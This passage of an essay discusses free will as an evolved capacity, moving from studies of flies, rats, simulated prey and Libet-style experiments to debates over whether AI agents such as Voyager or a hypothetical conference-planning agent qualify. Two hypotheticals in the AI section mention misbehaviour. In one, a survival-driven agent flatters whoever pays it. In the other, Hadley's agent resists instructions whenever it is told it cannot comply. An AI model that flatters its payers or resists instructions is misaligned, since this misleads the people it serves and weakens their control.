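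There is less direct evidence that variability evolved because it was useful. A cockroach runs away from a puff of air, but its angle of escape varies so much that a predator cannot tell where to aim. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, linked unpredictable escape paths in desert rodents to success in evading predators. Brembs's theory predicts this, though rodents that escape less predictably may also differ in other ways, such as speed.

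Maye and colleagues suggest that variable turning may also help flies find food. In the patterned drum, the gaps between the flies' turns had nearly the distribution that is mathematically best for finding scarce, scattered food. Unpredictability might therefore have been a side effect of efficient searching. Researchers could separate the two explanations by breeding flies that differ in how variably they turn, releasing predators among them, and counting the survivors.

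Critics of Brembs can accept that variability evolved and still object that unpredictability is not choice. He partly agrees, since nobody holds a person responsible for harm done during an epileptic seizure. He considers variability necessary for free will but not sufficient. He adopts a two-stage model, but most of his evidence concerns the first stage, variability. In 1967, for example, the geneticist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube with a light at the other, and only some ran to the light. When he retested the two groups separately, the same percentage of each ran to the light. Benzer said that each fly makes its own decision, but flies with identical built-in odds of running would have given the same result.

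The experiment with the infrared beam comes closer to choice, because the fly learns which of its movements brings on the heat and stops making that movement. This is control, but the fly can do it without comparing left with right before it turns.

Brembs also describes leech nervous systems removed from the body, in which the same electrical pulse sometimes started the pattern for swimming and sometimes the one for crawling. He says that leeches and flies "could and can behave differently in identical environments", and he connects this with the idea that a free agent could have done otherwise. But the nervous system may have changed between pulses. George Graham required that people be able to act differently with the same internal state as well as the same surroundings, and neither the leeches nor the flies show that.

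### What a rat's brain does at a fork

Planning requires an animal to represent things that have not happened. Some of the best evidence that animals do this comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals use for memory and navigation. It contains "place cells", which each fire mainly when the animal is in a certain place. Researchers can record many of these cells at once and work out where a rat is from its brain activity alone.

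Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, decoded rats' locations from the activity of CA3 neurons in mazes built from T-shaped junctions. When a rat paused at a junction, the decoded location moved away from its body, sweeping down one arm of the maze and then the other in less than half a second. The sweeps went ahead of the rat more often than behind it, so the rat was probably not just recalling where it had been.

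In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that as rats approached a fork, activity in the hippocampus alternated rapidly and regularly between representing the two paths, each for about an eighth of a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger near the fork but did not appear to directly control which path the rat took.

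Other recordings do predict the route. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, rats ran along a shared stem before turning left or right, and their brain activity on the stem predicted the turn better than chance. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* examines activity before the rats left the start box. On average, 64% of the cells active there represented paths the rats took on the way out.

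The cells in these rats may have represented only the route to a goal, and not the goal itself. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* tested this with six rats and four routes, two of which led to the same place. Activity at the start differed even between these two routes. A rat also need not deliberate if food is always in the arm it did not visit last time, because a memory of the previous run is enough to predict its next turn.

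The evidence is more contested for "replay", in which place cells fire in a rapid sequence, usually while the rat is resting or eating. Mugan and MacIver (2019), in *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, link replay to planning and cite a 2013 study by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster in which rats searched an open arena for food. Before a rat set off for a remembered place, the sequences often traced the path it was about to take.

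Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported the opposite in 2021. They designed a maze task that encouraged replay just before rats made a choice that depended on memory. The replay favoured places where the rat had found rewards before and places it had not visited recently, and it did not match the arm the rat chose next. They concluded that replay helps store memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

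Their result does not undermine Johnson and Redish's, because sweeps at a junction and replay during a pause occur with different brain rhythms and may have different functions. A planner's thoughts also would not always match her next action. A chess player spends much of her time on moves she rejects. Similarly, if rats deliberate, they should represent both arms of the maze, and they seem to. But a brain could represent both arms without comparing them. The recordings therefore support the claim that rats have the representations needed for something like Briegel's rehearsal in memory. To show that rats use these representations to choose, researchers would have to disrupt the sweeps without disturbing anything else and see whether the rats then chose worse.

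### When planning beats habit

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used simulations to study what animals might gain from planning. The simulated prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach a refuge at least fourteen moves away. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It pursued the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

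The researchers compared prey that planned with prey that followed habits. Before every move, a planner could simulate up to 5,000 situations that might follow, including the predator's likely responses. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4,096 (4⁶) possible sequences of six moves, so even the best planner could examine less than half of the journey.

A simulated prey that relied on habit picked a whole route from those that had previously led to safety, and followed it to the end. Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) quotes MacIver comparing this to the way people keep typing an old password for a while after changing it.

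The first set of simulations resembled open water, with no obstacles, and varied how far the prey could see, from one cell to five. Prey that saw further survived more often, and planning helped them more. Yet prey that relied on habit did about as well as the best planners at every range. Nearly all the successful routes followed the edges of the grid, so there was little for a planner to work out.

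The second set added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of cells with an obstacle. They generated 20 layouts at each of ten levels of clutter and ran each layout with five starting positions for the predator. The percentages below follow from the formula:

| Clutter | Cells with obstacles | Successful routes | Survival |
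|---|---|---|---|
| Low (H up to 0.3) | Up to about 5% | Mostly along the edges | No significant difference between planning and habit |
| Middle (H from 0.4 to 0.6) | About 8% to 15% | Varied, with obstacles used as cover | Much higher with planning |
| High (H from 0.7 to 0.9) | About 19% to 32% | One or two passages | No significant difference between planning and habit |

Average survival in the 2019 paper by Mugan and MacIver ran from roughly 10% to 50% across these levels, so even prey that planned often died. In the same paper, some prey followed habits in sheltered areas and began to plan when they were about to enter exposed ones. In the layouts that favoured planning, these prey relied on habit 75% to 85% of the time, and their survival rate was only 9% lower than that of prey that planned all the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. An animal could therefore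 get most of the benefit by planning only occasionally, which would make a brain capable of planning easier to sustain.

Planning gave prey an advantage only when they could see far and their surroundings were moderately cluttered. When the researchers let planners see only a few cells ahead in the layouts with the most varied routes, the planners lost their advantage over far-sighted prey that relied on habit. They often lost sight of the predator and made fatal mistakes. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became more useful after vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see about a hundred times further than in water, and particularly in savanna-like country with patches of cover.

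### How far to trust the simulations

Once a simulated prey acting on habit had picked a route, it could not turn aside, even if the predator was waiting at the next corner. A real animal that cannot plan can still turn away from a predator, as the lizard turns away from the stone. The simulations therefore show that planning beats following a fixed route, but not that it beats a good set of reflexes. Mugan and MacIver took the habits from the planners' own successes so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge. But the comparison that matters for evolution is probably between prey that plan and prey that react to the predator.

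The planners also had advantages that no animal has. They knew where every obstacle was and had an accurate model of the predator's behavior, and the predator did not plan. Their computing also placed no burden on them, as it would on an animal with a brain. Mugan and MacIver acknowledge in the paper's supplement that their planning method is not biologically feasible and that a single run among obstacles took about two hours of computing. They see the planners' survival as an upper limit that animals might approach by methods that need less computing, such as choosing a series of subgoals.

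Lizards pose a problem for the theory because many live on land and have good eyesight, but there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver consider several explanations, including that lizards may plan but haven't been studied enough, and that they may stand too close to the ground to see over the grass. They seem to favour a third, that planning is too demanding for a small, cool brain. Birds and mammals over a kilogram have brains 10 to 40 times heavier than those of cold-blooded animals of the same size, and warmth speeds up neurons. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that living in a landscape where planning is useful is not enough for animals to evolve it.

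Researchers have since built a physical version of the task for live mice. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022), each mouse spent five days crossing an arena while a robot chased it and puffed air at it. The researchers also tested planning programs and worked out how much a program could compute in the time a running mouse would allow. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares mice in such an arena with artificial agents that learn by trial and error. The arena has 331 hexagonal cells and obstacles to hide behind, and thirsty mice risk meeting the robot to reach water.

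A well-practised habit might let a mouse escape as often as a planning program does, so matching escape rates do not show that the mouse plans. Moving the obstacles overnight would be a better test. A mouse relying on habit should at first run its old route, while a mouse that plans should change its route as soon as it sees the new layout.

### Libet's clock

Unlike mice, people can say when they decided to do something, and in 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues used such reports to time decisions. Five volunteers watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and moved a hand whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see in a single recording, so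 Libet averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

When the volunteers had not planned ahead, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before their muscles became active, but the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before. Many people concluded that the brain decides first and the conscious decision comes too late to affect the movement. Libet himself thought people still had time to cancel it.

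The argument assumes that the brain has already decided when the build-up begins. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene challenged this in 2012 with a model in which activity x changes in each short interval Δt by

(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a steady push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, and kx is a leak that pulls the activity back down. The last term is random noise, where c sets its size and ξ is drawn afresh at each time step. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. The push alone is too weak to bring x to the threshold, so the exact moment of movement depends on the noise.

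If researchers line up many runs of this model at the moment each crosses the threshold and average what came before, they get a gradual rise like the readiness potential, because they have selected moments when the noise had drifted upwards. Similarly, a share price that moves at random will on average have risen in the hour before each new high, even though nobody decided an hour earlier that it would reach one.

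Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting volunteers with clicks at random moments and asking them to move as quickly as possible when they heard one. If the model is right, people should respond fastest when their brain activity is already near the threshold. The fastest responses followed a build-up resembling the start of a readiness potential, even though the volunteers could not have predicted the clicks.

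If the model is right, the brain commits to the movement when the build-up crosses the threshold, much closer to the time of the reported urge. The start of the build-up is then not an unconscious decision, which removes the main reason for thinking that the decision comes long before awareness of it. But the model does not show that awareness *causes* the movement, and other models may explain the recordings as well.

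The volunteers in Libet's experiment had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared such arbitrary choices with ones that mattered, using data from 18 people. On each trial, participants chose between two charities. In the important trials, the chosen charity could receive $1,000, while in the arbitrary trials each charity could receive $500 whichever one they picked. The usual readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not before important ones.

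The simplest explanation is that noise determines the choice when people have no reason to prefer one option, and their preferences determine it when they do. Alternatively, deliberation may produce other electrical activity that hides the build-up. Either way, Libet's findings about moving a hand on a whim do not necessarily apply to decisions about a job or a crime.

Brembs sets Libet's experiments aside because he does not think free will requires consciousness. Verschure cannot dismiss them on that ground, since his conditions include experiencing one's actions as one's own. He objects instead that simple laboratory tasks suppress the behaviour that would reveal an agent, and that stimulus–response tasks can reveal only a stimulus–response mind. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, since the experiments on tethered flies revealed a good deal with almost no stimulus. But it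 fits Libet's task, in which the volunteers had nothing to predict and nothing to gain from moving at the right time.

### Plans that change later behaviour

Researchers can better test whether intentions matter by giving some people an intention and seeing what they do. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed a method for this in the 1990s. Researchers take people who share a goal, such as taking a pill every day, and randomly assign some of them to form an "if-then" plan for exactly when and how to act on it, such as "If I have finished my breakfast, then I will take my pill." The others have only the goal. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the planners act on their goal more often, forming the plan is the likely cause.

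Flu vaccination is a good example because clinics record who gets vaccinated. Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported in 2011 on a company that sent its employees reminders about free vaccination. About 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those whose reminder also prompted them to write down a date and time, or about one more vaccination for every 24 people.

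In a 2006 meta-analysis, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans, with more than 8,000 participants. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one. A meta-analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, which first appeared in 2024, covers 642 tests. Its average effects range from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. At the lower end, the average person with a plan would do better than about 61% of the people without one.

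These averages may be somewhat too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish and many rely on what people say they did. Even so, an effect this widespread is hard to dismiss. Mele has used such experiments to argue against the view that conscious intentions never have any effect. A sceptic can reply that the brain processes underlying the plan caused the action and that being aware of the plan made no difference. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they do not compare conscious plans with otherwise identical unconscious ones.

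This hardly matters for List's account, which requires only that people's intentions make a difference to what they do. The trials compare people who have a particular intention with similar people who lack it. They also illustrate how planning and habit can work together. Someone who has decided to take her pill after breakfast does not need to deliberate again each morning, because finishing breakfast prompts her to take it. By planning ahead, she has set up something like a reflex, which saves effort much as the simulated prey did by planning only at the edge of open ground.

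### Why none of this tests determinism

Testing determinism directly would require replaying a fly's turn from exactly the same state, as van Inwagen imagined replaying Alice's choice. Repeating an experiment doesn't do this, because the fly's brain has changed slightly by the second turn. If the fly now turns the other way, a determinist can attribute the difference to that change and an indeterminist to chance. Better measurements would not settle the disagreement, because in an unstable system even a tiny unmeasured difference could change the outcome.

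The noise in Schurger's model stands for whatever influences the researchers have not measured, and these could be fully determined. The simulated predators could likewise run on pseudo-random numbers, as Taylor and Dennett's chess programs do, so the advantage of planning in the simulations does not depend on real chance.

The experiments can test whether a creature's behaviour depends on its internal representations, learning or intentions. The strongest results come from changing one of these. Heat changed which way flies turned, and writing down a date changed whether people went to a clinic. The recordings from rats are weaker evidence of control, because nobody altered the sweeps to see whether the rats' behaviour changed. The simulations show only that natural selection could have favoured planning. An incompatibilist can accept all of these results, since someone who keeps an appointment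 because she planned to may still have been unable to plan otherwise.

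## Arguments about whether artificial systems qualify

If free will is a capacity that evolved while the laws of physics stayed the same, a system does not lack it merely because it is a machine. Computers and brains are both made of parts that understand nothing. List therefore argues that we should apply the same conditions to machines as to people. Dennett, Mitchell and Verschure also think that engineers could in principle build an artificial agent.

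People who see free will as an evolved capacity for prediction and control disagree about what an artificial system would need to qualify. Their main disagreement is over whether a free agent must have needs of its own, as living things do because they have to keep themselves alive.

### When an explanation needs a chooser

List's method comes from Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Dennett held that anything we can predict well and in detail this way is, by definition, an intentional system. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer. He treats success with the intentional stance as *evidence* of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

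A system has free will, according to List, only if viewing it as a choosing agent is clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test. One can say that it wants the room to be at 20 °C, believes that the room is colder, and so chooses to switch on the heating, but it is simpler to say that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit, and this explanation leaves nothing out.

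List also excludes a simple chess computer, because its behaviour can be described without mentioning options or goals. The computer scores every legal move and plays the best one, but one can also describe it as a rule that turns each position into exactly one next position. This exclusion is less convincing, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions and nobody could write the whole rule out. The only usable way to state it is "play whichever move scores highest", which mentions both a goal and options. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this. Since he allows free will to come in degrees, he could also say that the chess computer has an extremely narrow form of it.

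Explanations of what people do fail if they leave out choice. A political scientist who wants to explain someone's vote has to mention the parties on the ballot and what the voter thought of them, and a description of neurons could not replace that explanation. List thinks this may also be true of complex AI systems. After a crash, investigators ask why a self-driving car drove on *rather than* stopping. A good answer, such as that the car mistook a cyclist for a shadow, treats stopping as something it could have done. An incompatibilist will reject this use of "could" for the car, as for Ana at the café.

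In a 2024 draft, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent. In the later version, he asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to do so, a test that more machines are likely to pass.

### Prompts, predictability and consciousness

Most AI systems do nothing until someone gives them an instruction. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should therefore see their agency as part of a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List answers that a system may have free will only during the phases in which it is making choices, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant in winter. Some of these phases could be long, as with a military drone he imagines that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. His answer seems right as far as it goes, since a human assistant who does only what her employer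 assigns still makes choices while she works.

List also does not require a free agent to be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know that he will order a soft drink, but he still chooses it. Unpredictability is also easy to build into a machine. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, Hadley imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea and then either drinks it or leaves it. Two wheels behind a panel could make its decisions hard to predict. Ten cogs with different gear ratios would give it ten billion internal states, and an outside observer could not tell its decisions from random ones.

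Language models usually pick each word partly at random, using computer-generated numbers. List and Verschure agree that this randomness does not help make a system free, since neither thinks human freedom depends on chance.

List also separates free will from consciousness. He thinks a system could choose and control its actions without any experience, like the "zombies" that some philosophers imagine, which behave as people do but feel nothing. Something could also have experiences without choosing anything. The two probably occur together in people and other complex animals, but List sees no reason to make consciousness part of the definition of free will. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires caring about it, and that caring requires feeling, will disagree with him about the first condition, intentional agency.

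### Martela's two agents

List does not claim that any current system has free will, but the philosopher Frank Martela argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will". By this he means that observers have to assume free will to understand and predict what these agents do. His abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, names two cases.

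Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, gives its long-term goal as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". A language model chooses each task and writes a program to carry it out. According to *Voyager* (2023), the paper that introduced it, the agent then uses feedback from the game, errors from its programs and its own check on whether it has succeeded. Suppose its task is to make an iron pickaxe and it has no sticks. An observer who knows this can predict that it will go and cut wood, but could not, in practice, predict anything from the billions of numbers inside the language model alone.

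The second case, Spitenik, is an imaginary assassin drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. If its target locked the front door and it flew round to an open window, the natural explanation would be that it wanted to reach him and saw another way in. Martela thinks any viable explanation of either agent's behavior must attribute goals, alternatives and intentions to it.

A system does not qualify as an agent just because it is useful to explain its behaviour by its desires. We can predict a cartoon mouse by assuming that it wants cheese, even though the animator decides where it goes. Joon Sung Park and colleagues created "generative agents", characters in a simulated town who each start with a one-paragraph description of who they are. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Park's team compared these agents to "animated Disney characters" and denied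 that their behaviour implied genuine agency.

Voyager differs from the mouse because nobody decides its individual steps and giving it a different task would change what it does. Its goals therefore make a difference in the sense that List requires for control. This supports Martela's conclusion better than the fact that observers find it useful to talk about goals. The drone is weaker evidence because it is fictional, so its behavior is simply stipulated.

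Martela distinguishes functional free will from "physical" free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of causes, and he does not claim that AI has physical free will. According to List, this distinction makes functional free will sound second-rate. He holds that there is only one kind of free will and that it belongs to agents rather than particles.

Neither of them thinks free will would make a machine fully responsible. Martela told ZME Science (*Does AI have free will?*) that we can blame a drone much as we blame a dog that attacks a child, and try to teach it better. But he said the developer, like the dog's owner, is still mainly responsible.

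### Verschure's six capacities

Verschure thinks Martela's kind of argument invites a mistake that he names after Gorgias, a Greek teacher of rhetoric. The mistake is to credit a system with agency because it produces persuasive words. He wants to look at how the system works instead, and he proposes that free will, which he calls "Responsible Autonomy", requires six capacities together:

| Capacity | What it means | His verdict on current AI |
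|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Keeping internal activity separate enough from present events to simulate what else might happen | Shallow. Training fixes the system's representations, and it does not rebuild them from its own experience |
| Endogenous drive | Having goals that arise from an inner need to keep oneself going | Absent. People supply the objectives through rewards, fine-tuning or prompts |
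| Leeway | Generating alternatives from one's own history and causal model of the world | Absent. The alternatives come from human data, and random sampling only varies them |
| Normative self-governance | Inferring what others want and which norms apply, weighing these against one's own needs, and holding back impulses | Absent. The system conforms to norms that people trained into it and cannot revise them |
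| Diachronic integrity | Keeping to intentions and commitments over time despite disturbances | Approximate at best. Longer memory is not the same as commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Telling what one caused oneself from what other agents or physics caused | Absent. The system does not compare intention, action and outcome against a model of itself |

He arrives at the list by asking what goes wrong when each capacity is missing. For instance, a creature with drives and options but no norms is what Harry Frankfurt called a "wanton". It acts on its strongest desire and does not care which desire that is.

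Verschure concludes that no current AI system comes close to Responsible Autonomy, and that people are to blame for any harm these systems do. He thinks engineers could in principle build and measure each of the six capacities it requires, so he does not attribute the systems' shortcomings to their being made of silicon. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026) describes a design for doing this, along with a test. He also thinks a person and an AI system could have the six capacities jointly, if the person supplied what the system lacked rather than merely signing off on its decisions.

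Some of Verschure's verdicts are disputable. An agent such as Voyager compares what it set out to do with what happened, although it has no rich model of itself. Verschure grants that game-playing programs trained by playing against themselves may partly have active decoupling and diachronic integrity, because they invent new strategies and pursue subgoals over many moves. He still denies them the other four capacities, arguing that all their computations serve a reward that somebody else specified.

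An external reward is a strange reason to deny such a program leeway, because leeway concerns where an agent's options come from, and the program's options come largely from its own games. If an external reward is enough for the program to fail on leeway, norms and ownership as well as drive, the four verdicts are not independent, because they all depend on whether a system must have goals of its own.

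### One week's work on two lists

Suppose that on Monday a charity asks a language-model agent to organise a conference for 80 people by Friday, with a budget of £12,000. The agent keeps notes, writes to venues and books a hall. On Wednesday the hall's boiler fails. The agent finds two replacements and books the more expensive one, because the cheaper one has stairs and the agent's notes mention guests in wheelchairs. On Thursday a caterer asks it to approve an extra £3,000, and it refuses because this would exceed the budget. On Friday it reports what it has done.

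| What happened | List | Verschure |
|---|---|---|
| It started because the charity asked | No obstacle, since it makes choices once it has started | No endogenous drive |
| It planned ahead and kept notes | Intentional agency | Shallow decoupling, since its model of the world stayed as training left it |
| It compared two halls | Alternative possibilities | No leeway, since its ideas came from human data |
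| It chose a hall because of the wheelchairs | Causal control | No self-governance, since people trained it to care about access |
| It kept to the budget on Thursday | Richer agency than a single reply would show | Something like diachronic integrity |
| It reported, "I booked the second hall" | Not required | No ownership, since it only produced a sentence about itself |

List's test for control is fairly easy to apply here. The agent would have booked the cheaper hall if it had not aimed to accommodate wheelchairs. Given that aim, it would have booked the more expensive hall even if the venues had worded their emails differently. So the aim made the difference, rather than any particular pattern of numbers in the computer. If explanations of the week's events would be worse without mentioning aims and options, List would have good reason to say that the agent exercised free will.

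Verschure could accept this account of what the agent did. He objects that the charity supplied the aim, and that the developers and the people who wrote the training data supplied nearly everything the agent used to pursue it. The agent also had nothing to lose, because only the charity would have suffered if the agent had booked a hall with no roof.

### Machines without a metabolism

Farnsworth had already argued for a similar requirement in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017). List quotes his conclusion that the main obstacle for present robots is "their lack of being a Kantian whole". Kant described an organism as something whose parts exist by means of one another. The heart pumps the blood that keeps the lungs alive, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart beating. A robot's wheels do nothing to produce its battery. This mutual dependence of parts in an organism is the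 organisational closure that Farnsworth also requires for causal independence.

He requires it because free will is self-determination, which requires a self. An organism draws its own boundary by continually rebuilding what is inside it, but a machine's boundary seems to lie wherever an engineer chooses to draw it. It is unclear, for example, whether the charity's agent includes its notes, the language model, or the cooling system in the data centre.

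One possible reply draws on List's account, which attributes free will to the AI system that makes the choices and not to the computer that runs it, just as it attributes free will to a person and not to her brain. The notes and the language model would be part of the agent because changing them changes its goals and how it pursues them. The cooling system would not, because replacing it would leave the choices the same. This boundary is vaguer than a cell membrane, but an engineer could not draw it arbitrarily.

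Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that agency is not computational, so no algorithm could have it as an organism does. Before an animal can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is and which of countless facts matter to it. An algorithm starts after this step, because somebody has already defined the problem and decided what counts as data.

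Rules for picking out the relevant facts would require further rules to decide when those rules were relevant, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms can do without such rules because they have to maintain themselves. Sugar matters to a bacterium from the start because the bacterium would fall apart without food.

The charity's agent appears to be a counterexample, since nobody told it that a broken boiler mattered to a conference. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that it borrowed this sense of relevance from people, who care about cold halls and wrote the text it learned from. That may well be true, but the agent would still have the ability to pick out what is relevant. The regress also shows only that no agent can find what is relevant by consulting one rule after another. A trained network does not do this, even though it runs on a computer, and neither does a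 brain.

In the epilogue of *Free Agents*, Mitchell suggests that general intelligence may depend on agency, because animals became intelligent in order to act, and they learn what causes what by acting and seeing what changes. A system that only received data could not learn this way. He allows that machines could learn by acting, including software that acts in a simulated world. Voyager partly does this, since it finds out which of its programs work by running them, but its language model learned from text.

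Mitchell's reliance on chance raises a further difficulty for computers, because engineers design them so that noise in the circuits almost never changes a result. If a free agent's physical details must leave its future open, an ordinary computer's future may not be open enough. A designer could add a source of quantum randomness, but Mitchell does not think randomness alone gives an agent any control.

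### Whether goals must come from a need to survive

The main dispute is about where an agent's goals must come from. Verschure thinks a free agent's goals must be rooted in its own striving to persist, an idea he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. List's conditions require goals but do not restrict their origin. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that his notion of autonomy is ambiguous. It draws on Robert Kane's problem of origination, which concerns whether an agent is the source of its own purposes.

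A free agent's goals need not all promote its survival. A prisoner on hunger strike is acting against her survival, but few people would say that refusing food makes her less free.

Perhaps a person's goals must instead have grown out of needs for food, safety and company as she developed, but this makes free will depend on an agent's history. Verschure grants that a manipulated person may still be able to govern herself, so it is hard to see why an agent whose goal came from a programmer could not govern itself.

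A better version of the requirement concerns how the agent is organised now. Verschure says an agent governs itself only when it weighs norms against its own needs, so that neither simply overrides the other. The hunger striker has to weigh her cause against her hunger. The charity's agent would give up nothing whether it worked through the night or abandoned the conference.

List's best reply is that needing to survive would give an agent another motive but apparently no more control over what it does. A second agent could be exactly like the first except that it has to earn its computing time and stops for good if it runs out. It would have a stake in the result, but when choosing between the halls it would have the same options and the same ability to respond to reasons. It might even choose worse, for instance by flattering whoever pays it instead of telling them that the budget is too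 small.

Verschure can answer that the comparison leaves out how easily someone could replace the first agent's goals. If the charity types a new instruction, the agent will plan a jumble sale as readily as a conference. People change their goals too, but a new goal usually has to compete with things they already care about. This difference explains why the agent can seem like an extension of the people who use it.

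The difference is that the agent lacks a settled set of concerns that a new instruction would have to satisfy, but this difference does not depend on survival. Living things first acquired such concerns because they had to stay alive, but a machine might acquire them through training. A developer could train an agent to refuse any task that would cheat the charity's guests, and it might keep refusing however often someone asked. Verschure would object that the developer had imposed this concern. But parents impose many concerns on their children, and children did not choose to need food either. Since a need to survive is only one way for an agent to have lasting concerns, List seems right not to make it a condition of free will.

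A designer could also make an agent value independence. Hadley describes a deterministic agent of this kind, which does otherwise when someone challenges it by saying that it cannot. It can also set itself such challenges and so build up a record of having acted differently. Hadley thinks that a computer could in principle have free will of this kind. The agent would have a goal that is unrelated to survival and leads it to resist instructions. However, if it always responded to such challenges, anyone could manipulate it by telling it that it couldn't do something.

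### Whether the capacity has to have evolved

Even if an agent needs a stake in its own survival, it need not have evolved, because engineers could try to build that stake in. Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, sketch a machine that protects one of its internal states against disturbance. A neural network connected to the machine would threaten that state whenever it misclassified something, so the machine would have something to lose from mistakes. Neven and colleagues also suggest that the machine might experience the state as pleasant, but this is speculation, as they offer no way to check it from outside. The rest of the idea does not depend on feelings, and they conjecture that such a machine would learn better than one with nothing to protect.

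Dennett gave a more elaborate example in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can be frozen in a capsule until then. You need a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years. You cannot foresee what it will encounter, so you design it to make its own plans, which may drift away from anything you intended.

A critic might say that the robot's goals are really yours, because you built it to serve you. Dennett answered that natural selection similarly built our ancestors as machines for passing on genes. If being built for a purpose meant that a robot had no goals of its own, we would have none either.

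A defender of the self-maintenance view can point out that the robot has to keep itself going by finding its own energy and avoiding damage, so it comes closer to having an endogenous drive than the charity's agent does. Dennett's example therefore shows that a designed agent can have goals of its own, but not that an agent without any needs can.

One could still argue that evolution is essential because a system without an evolutionary history has no meanings or goals. Mitchell's account could support this argument, since it holds that a pattern of firing in a rabbit's brain means "hawk" partly because rabbits whose brains responded properly to hawks left more descendants. But an exact copy of a wild squirrel, assembled atom by atom in a laboratory, would judge the distance to the next branch as well as the original despite having no ancestors. Anyone predicting its jumps would have to attribute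 the same goals to it.

AI systems also have a kind of selection history. Training repeatedly changes a network and keeps what improves its performance, which can explain why an internal pattern responds to hawks and not to pigeons. An animal's evolutionary history is strong evidence that its abilities serve it, and a guide to what engineers may have left out of a machine, but this does not make the history part of the capacity. Verschure says that engineers could build all six of his capacities, so he cannot treat evolutionary history as part of them either.

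### Dennett on machines that make promises

Dennett thought artificial agents were possible but unwise to build. In an essay in *Possible Minds* (2019), he wrote that they could in principle become as autonomous as any person. He saw no need for them, because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and people need intelligent tools instead. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an article for *The Atlantic*, he warned against AI systems that pass for human and wanted heavy penalties for those who make them. People take the intentional stance towards anything that talks fluently, and he feared that others would exploit this.

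One of Dennett's reasons in the 2019 essay was that some artificial agents cannot make credible promises. A person who breaks a contract can lose her money, her freedom or her good name, but a program that someone can copy and restore has little to fear from punishment. Dennett compared such a robot to Superman, who is too invulnerable for his promises to be credible. So the charity's agent might negotiate well with a caterer, but it could not join the "Moral Agent Club", whose members have to answer for what they do.

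This gives vulnerability a clearer purpose than Verschure's argument about goals does, because it explains why we might refuse to rely on a machine's word even if the machine gave it freely. List also separates free will from moral responsibility. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will but are not morally responsible, because responsibility also requires moral understanding. If Dennett is right, it requires having something to lose too. Engineers could give a machine something to lose, for example by making sure that no copy of it existed. Dennett allowed for such provisions but added that people might later waive them.

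## Tests and observations of AI systems

Researchers have recorded a rat's brain representing both arms of a maze before the rat chose one, but nobody altered those representations to see whether the choice changed. That experiment is fairly easy in AI systems. A language model, like the one behind the charity's agent, writes text one word or part of a word at a time. For each position in the text, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these numbers, overwrite some, and let the model continue writing.

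### Planning a rhyme

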